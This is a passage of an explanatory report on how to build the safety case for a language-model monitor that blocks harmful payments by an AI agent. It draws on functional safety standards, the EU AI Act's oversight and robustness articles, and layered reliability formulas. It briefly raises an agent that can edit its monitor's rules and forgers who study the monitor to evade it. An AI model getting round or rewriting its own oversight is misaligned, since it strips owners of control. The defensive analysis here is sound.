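Most owners buy the model behind their monitor and cannot inspect how its developer trained it. Nuclear operators have a similar difficulty with ready-made devices that contain software. EDF Energy (2024) describes a two-part framework for such devices. The first part is an assessment of how the manufacturer developed the device, and the second is a set of independent checks, such as black-box tests, proof-test records and experience from earlier use. If the first part has gaps, the operator has to compensate, for example with statistical tests. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports that EDF Energy's nuclear infrastructure now incorporates the university's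 methods for such tests.

For an AI monitor, the second leg should contain at least five kinds of evidence:

1. **A defined set of demands.** The owner lists the kinds of harmful action, estimates how common each is and explains the estimates. The list also names the harms that the monitor does not cover.
2. **Blind tests.** People who do not develop the monitor write new cases and keep them secret. They fix the number of tests and permitted misses in advance and report every run, including failed ones.
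3. **Tests in operation.** Dummy forgeries go through the live monitor and gateway. One new forgery each working day would supply 90 tests in a little over four months. A schedule for detecting outages needs shorter intervals, but it can reuse old cases.
4. **Rules for retesting.** The owner states which changes require a new blind test. Littlewood and colleagues regard recalibration data as another form of software, so a new prompt or blocking threshold should count as a change. Until the new version passes, the old one can run beside it and keep its power to block.
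5. **Field data.** The owner reports how many harmful payments the monitor blocked, how many others came to light later and how staff found them. A year with 20 known demands and no known miss supports a miss rate below 14% with 95% confidence, if random checks of released payments also found nothing.

The safety case has to be updated as this evidence accumulates. A result for an earlier model should stay in the record, but it should not be reported as the current model's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

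### Do the numbers give false precision?

Some engineers reject numerical reliability claims for software altogether. They argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a design fault, and that demanding a figure wastes effort and encourages self-deception. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. A research report for the Office for Nuclear Regulation found that risk analysts lack guidance on producing best estimates for software, so software failures can artificially dominate their results.

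A probability of failure on demand of 0.0005 can give false assurance when it is reported without the tests and assumptions behind it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that dropping the number does not remove the uncertainty. Engineers who prefer strict development rules still have to argue that those rules lead to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found that users of IEC 61508 did not agree on how reliable they could claim software to be when it was built to the rules for a given safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL certificate without a measured failure rate can therefore also give false assurance.

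They propose stating each claim with a level of confidence, and counting doubts about the evidence as part of the uncertainty. The payment agent's owner might report 99% confidence that version 12 of the monitor misses fewer than 5% of harmful payments like those in the test set, and add that this doesn't account for forgers who have studied the monitor. This is less impressive than a single figure, but it helps the owner decide what to do. Showing with the same confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 0.05% would take 9,209 new cases after every update, so an owner who expects monthly updates should pay for the independent layer instead.

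## What standards and the EU AI Act require of a monitor around an AI system

An owner who has gathered evidence for a monitor may want an assessor to confirm that the monitor meets a recognised standard, or may have to satisfy a regulator. Functional safety standards so far contain little about trained models. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and robustness for some systems but sets no numerical threshold for either.

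### Where TR 5469 places the agent and the monitor

The most relevant international document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI that performs part of a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The payment agent could involve all three: a language-model monitor, a rule engine in the gateway, and a coding agent that writes the gateway's rules.

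TR 5469 sorts AI by usage level, which depends on how much the AI can affect the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example around the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A language model that blocks payments |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide automatically | A model that warns staff when the monitor seems to be getting worse |
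| B1 | Used only in development, and can decide automatically | A coding agent that writes gateway rules and puts them into use |
| B2 | Used only in development, and cannot decide automatically | A model that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The payment agent, which determines how many demands arise |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept apart from it | A chatbot on the company's website |

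It also defines three technology classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review class I technology. They are not enough for class II, but developers can identify other methods that give the system the properties it needs. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods.

A language-model monitor that blocks payments belongs at level A1 and probably in class III. According to ISO/IEC, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements when it is based on a well-understood relationship between inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the model may be neither transparent nor complete, and compatibility is hard to show. Nobody can scientifically explain why a language model accepts one forged invoice and rejects another. A developer could use blind tests to argue for class II, but would have to persuade the assessor that the tests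 make up for the lack of an explanation.

The payment agent is at level C. Its technology class matters less because the safety case does not rely on the agent behaving well. The rule engine contains no AI, so engineers can apply existing standards to it directly. ISO 26262's pairing of a highly rated monitor with an unrated function and ASTM F3269's runtime assurance both use the same approach.

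An owner could move the language-model monitor to level C by not counting its risk reduction in the safety calculation. The rule engine would then have to meet the target without it. The payment agent's rule engine can't do this, because five of the 20 harmful payments a year take judgement to catch. Even if the rules caught all of the other 15, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would be 0.25, five times the limit that applies with the independent layer in place.

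If a team cannot directly show compliance with existing standards, TR 5469 has it examine three stages: collecting data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and producing outputs. The team chooses the properties that matter at each stage and derives acceptance criteria from them. For a payment monitor, a criterion for the data collection stage might be that the training data includes duplicates as well as forgeries. An owner who buys a finished model can usually check only the output stage.

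### No established route to a SIL claim

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI in its tables of software techniques only for fault correction, in which a program uses AI to repair faults while it runs. The standard lists this technique as "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4, though a team can still use it by justifying the choice. At SIL 1, the standard makes no recommendation for or against it. A classifier that blocks payments does not correct faults, so the entry does not apply to it.

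The rest of IEC 61508 is a harder obstacle because it assumes that engineers write a specification, turn it into code and check the code against it. ISO/IEC notes that mature functional safety standards do not currently cover AI, and that some forbid it. The next edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027, so the 2010 edition still applies.

ISO/IEC is also preparing the TS 22440 series to succeed TR 5469, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. Unlike TR 5469, a technical specification can set requirements that an assessor can check. But the series is still a draft, so it provides no settled basis for certification. The owner of a language-model monitor therefore has no established route to a SIL claim, although the gateway and its rules can follow the ordinary route.

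### Human oversight under Article 14

The AI Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to put in place.

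As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A button that only kills the process may not be enough, because it could, for example, leave an invoice migration half finished.

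*Recital 73*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override. Recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create duties by themselves. A gateway fits this description well, but an agent that can edit the monitor's rules would not satisfy the recital.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. There is no settled way for an inspector to test compliance with these requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice of method could decide whether a system passes. Claude Code's permission prompts would do well on a checklist that covers whether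 a person can refuse an action, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

### Robustness and backup under Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when it detects certain anomalies or when the system leaves set boundaries.

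Neither article sets a maximum miss rate, a PFD or a time limit for reaching a safe state. Article 15 also does not require diversity between a system and its backup. NATS's second flight-plan system was technical redundancy in the ordinary sense, but it stopped within 20 seconds of the first for the same reason.

Providers must state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Overall accuracy can be misleading when harmful actions are rare. If 20 of 200,000 payments are harmful, a monitor that allows every payment is 99.99% accurate, while one that catches 18 of the 20 but wrongly blocks 800 others is only 99.6% accurate. A buyer should therefore ask for the miss rate and the false-block rate separately.

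The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and harmonised standards could eventually add detail. A system that conforms to such standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

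### Which agents the Act covers, and when

The Act has no separate category for agents. The law firm ECIJA's note *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed that agents fall under the Act, even though the Act does not define the term. Whether Articles 14 and 15 apply depends on the agent's purpose.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk through product safety, for example as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of listed uses, including sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing credit and acting as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

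An agent that pays a company's suppliers does not obviously fit any of these uses, so Articles 14 and 15 probably do not bind its owner. They probably would if the company used the same agent to rank job applicants. A monitor could also be high-risk itself if it counts as a safety component, as a language model that guards an agent controlling a power grid might.

Splitting the work among several agents may not avoid the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, extend high-risk classification to linked agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines also give "safety component" its own meaning under the Act, so an engineer's label under IEC 61508 does not settle whether a component legally counts as one.

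The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CMS (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The European Parliament names the late standards as one reason for the delay. Until those dates, even the owner of a high-risk agent has no obligation under these two articles.

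### Three layers with separate contracts

Neither the Act nor TR 5469 gives an owner a formula for combining several safeguards into one reliability figure. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They argue that a safety check can certify only what it has the information to judge, and that this information becomes available at three different times.

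In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00. Before the robot sets off, a first check can compare its plan with the instructions and the house rules. Only a second check, which uses sensor data, can detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. Only a third, which runs while the robot is moving, can respond when a resident steps into the corridor. A check based only on the plan gives the same result whether Room 15 is open or closed, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

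Each of the three layers has a contract: if its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. If U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives

**P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O)**

This is exact and does not require the layers to fail independently. If the owner knows only each layer's separate success rate, a weaker result still holds:

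**P(safe) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2**

The reasoning behind the second formula is simple. If the layers fail in 5%, 10% and 8% of runs, at most 23% of runs can contain a failure, so at least 77% are safe. With the illustrative figures in the paper, the results are:

| Method | Calculation | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | 0.857 |
| Independent layers | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.787 |
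| Bound without independence | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | 0.770 |

The chain rule gives the highest value because Bensalem and colleagues assume that the first layer removes plans that would cause trouble later. They based the figures partly on published tests of other systems, so the table illustrates the method but is not evidence about a real robot.

The paper also offers a sharper lower bound, but owners should not use it because the formula actually gives an upper bound. It adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which gives 0.830 in the example, while the exact value for the same inputs is 0.826. The formula exceeds the true value by the share of runs in which all three layers fail, here 0.004. Adding back only two of the three pairs gives a valid lower bound of 0.81.

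Shared failures lower the system's failure rate when both components must work, as they must here, and raise it when either one is enough, as in a pair of redundant monitors. Suppose each component fails 10% of the time. If both must work, the system fails 19% of the time when their failures are independent and 10% when they always fail together. If either one is enough, the system fails 1% of the time when their failures are independent and 10% when they always fail together. An owner who builds every layer on the same language model may therefore lose little in the first arrangement but nearly all the benefit of redundancy in the second.

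### The contract formula applied to the payment agent

The same formula can combine the payment agent's outages, misses and fallback failures. Suppose outages contribute 0.0014, as with daily tests, the pair of monitors jointly misses 3%, and the fallback fails in 1% of the cases that reach it. If each rate is measured among the payments that passed the step before, the chain rule gives

PFD = 1 − 0.9986 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.0410

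Adding the three failure rates gives 0.0414. When each rate is small, this cautious method gives almost the same result as the other, and the owner does not need to know how the failures depend on each other. Both results meet the limit of 0.05. But the 3% came from a test of 1,000 proposals whose 95% upper limit was 4.1%. Using that figure raises the sum to 0.052, so the owner would need a better fallback or a larger test.

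These probabilities are per demand, whereas Bensalem and colleagues calculate theirs per run of the agent. The difference is large when harm is rare. Without a monitor, the payment agent would already have a P(safe) of 0.9999 per payment, because only one proposal in 10,000 is harmful. A contract guaranteeing 0.999 per payment would therefore be worthless to the agent's owner.

### How far the three-layer argument goes

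Bensalem and colleagues claim that three separately certified layers are the minimum. Their proof allows for a single component that performs all three checks at the right times, but they count it as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so the proof cannot show that such a component would be less safe. It does support the narrower point that nobody, including an assessor, can measure or audit the three probabilities separately without visible boundaries.

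The third layer also fits robots better than office software, since a payment has no trajectory to correct. In office software, the nearest equivalent is a second check when an action takes effect, such as the one that caught the insurance claim whose loss estimate had risen after approval.

The larger difficulty is estimating the probabilities. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier ones, so the steps of a session are not independent tests. A new model also requires new estimates for every layer. A contract normally provides no guarantee once its assumption fails, even slightly, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how much an unfamiliar plan differs from the tested ones. Bensalem and colleagues regard their formulas as a target for certification, and the methods for meeting it have yet to be developed.

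### From hazard analysis to a SIL target

In the 2023 paper, Khlaaf rejected hardware failure rates for AI and started from hazards instead of layers. In established practice, as at the chemical plant, developers use a hazard analysis to set a target SIL for each safety function, then choose techniques rigorous enough for that SIL.

Khlaaf sees two obstacles to using this process for AI. Analysts cannot quantify new and unpredictable failures well enough to set the tolerable risk for each hazard. Developers also cannot use methods such as static analysis and formal verification to show that a trained model meets those risk targets, because the model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn".

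Khlaaf's partial remedy borrows from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow. A general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions until someone sets them. Khlaaf has analysts describe the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. They then look for hazards in combinations of these, rank each hazard by severity and likelihood, and repeat the ranking after adding safeguards.

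The owner of the payment agent could limit its domain to registered suppliers, invoice formats that appeared in the tests, and amounts below $10,000. The gateway would send everything else to a clerk. If 2% of payments fell outside the domain, the clerk would receive 4,000 a year and need about 333 hours to review them at five minutes each. The payments inside the domain would resemble the test set more closely, so the measured miss rate would apply to them better. Bensalem and colleagues' operational layer performs this kind of domain check while the system runs.

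Khlaaf also separates safety from doing what the user wants. If an employee tells the agent to pay a private account, a monitor that treats a user's clear request as authorisation would allow the payment, even though it robs the company. The safety requirement has to be based on the hazard instead. For example, it could forbid payments to unregistered accounts, whoever asks for them.

The proposal does not determine a SIL, however, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work. Without a likelihood, an analyst can rank hazards but cannot calculate how reliable the monitor must be. For the payment agent, the assumed rate of 20 harmful payments a year serves as the likelihood.

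### Whether to borrow integrity levels

The first reason to borrow is that an owner can hardly fail a requirement for an "appropriate" level of robustness until someone turns it into a number. The payment agent's numerical target showed the need for the independent layer before anyone had tested a monitor, and the target did not depend on how the monitor works. Requirements for independence and regular proof tests are equally useful whether the monitor is a relay or a language model.

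Critics can object that integrity levels suit systems with stable specifications and known hazards, such as a pressure vessel, whose bursting pressure stays the same for years. In an AI agent deployment, the company changes its payment rules, the supplier replaces its models every few months, and forgers look for whatever the current version misses. ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the problems of verifying AI, and adds that a model which keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

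TR 5469 uses IEC 61508's definition of harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The financial loss from a forged payment fits this definition poorly, although TR 5469 acknowledges that safety functions can also reduce serious economic risks. An owner who applies the method to payments, privacy or reputation should say in the safety case that this is an analogy.

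These objections are strong reasons not to give a monitor a SIL label, but much weaker reasons not to calculate a target. No accepted equivalent of the development rules that come with a SIL exists for language models, so calling a monitor "SIL 1" on its miss rate alone would imply engineering work that was never done. The owner can still use the target to decide how much to test and whether to add another layer.

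The objections are also weaker for the gateway's account check and its handling of missing verdicts, because both have stable specifications. If a vendor advertises a monitor with a SIL 2 certificate, the buyer should therefore ask which component the certificate covers. A certificate for the gateway would be valuable, but it would not reduce the number of forged invoices that the language model accepts.
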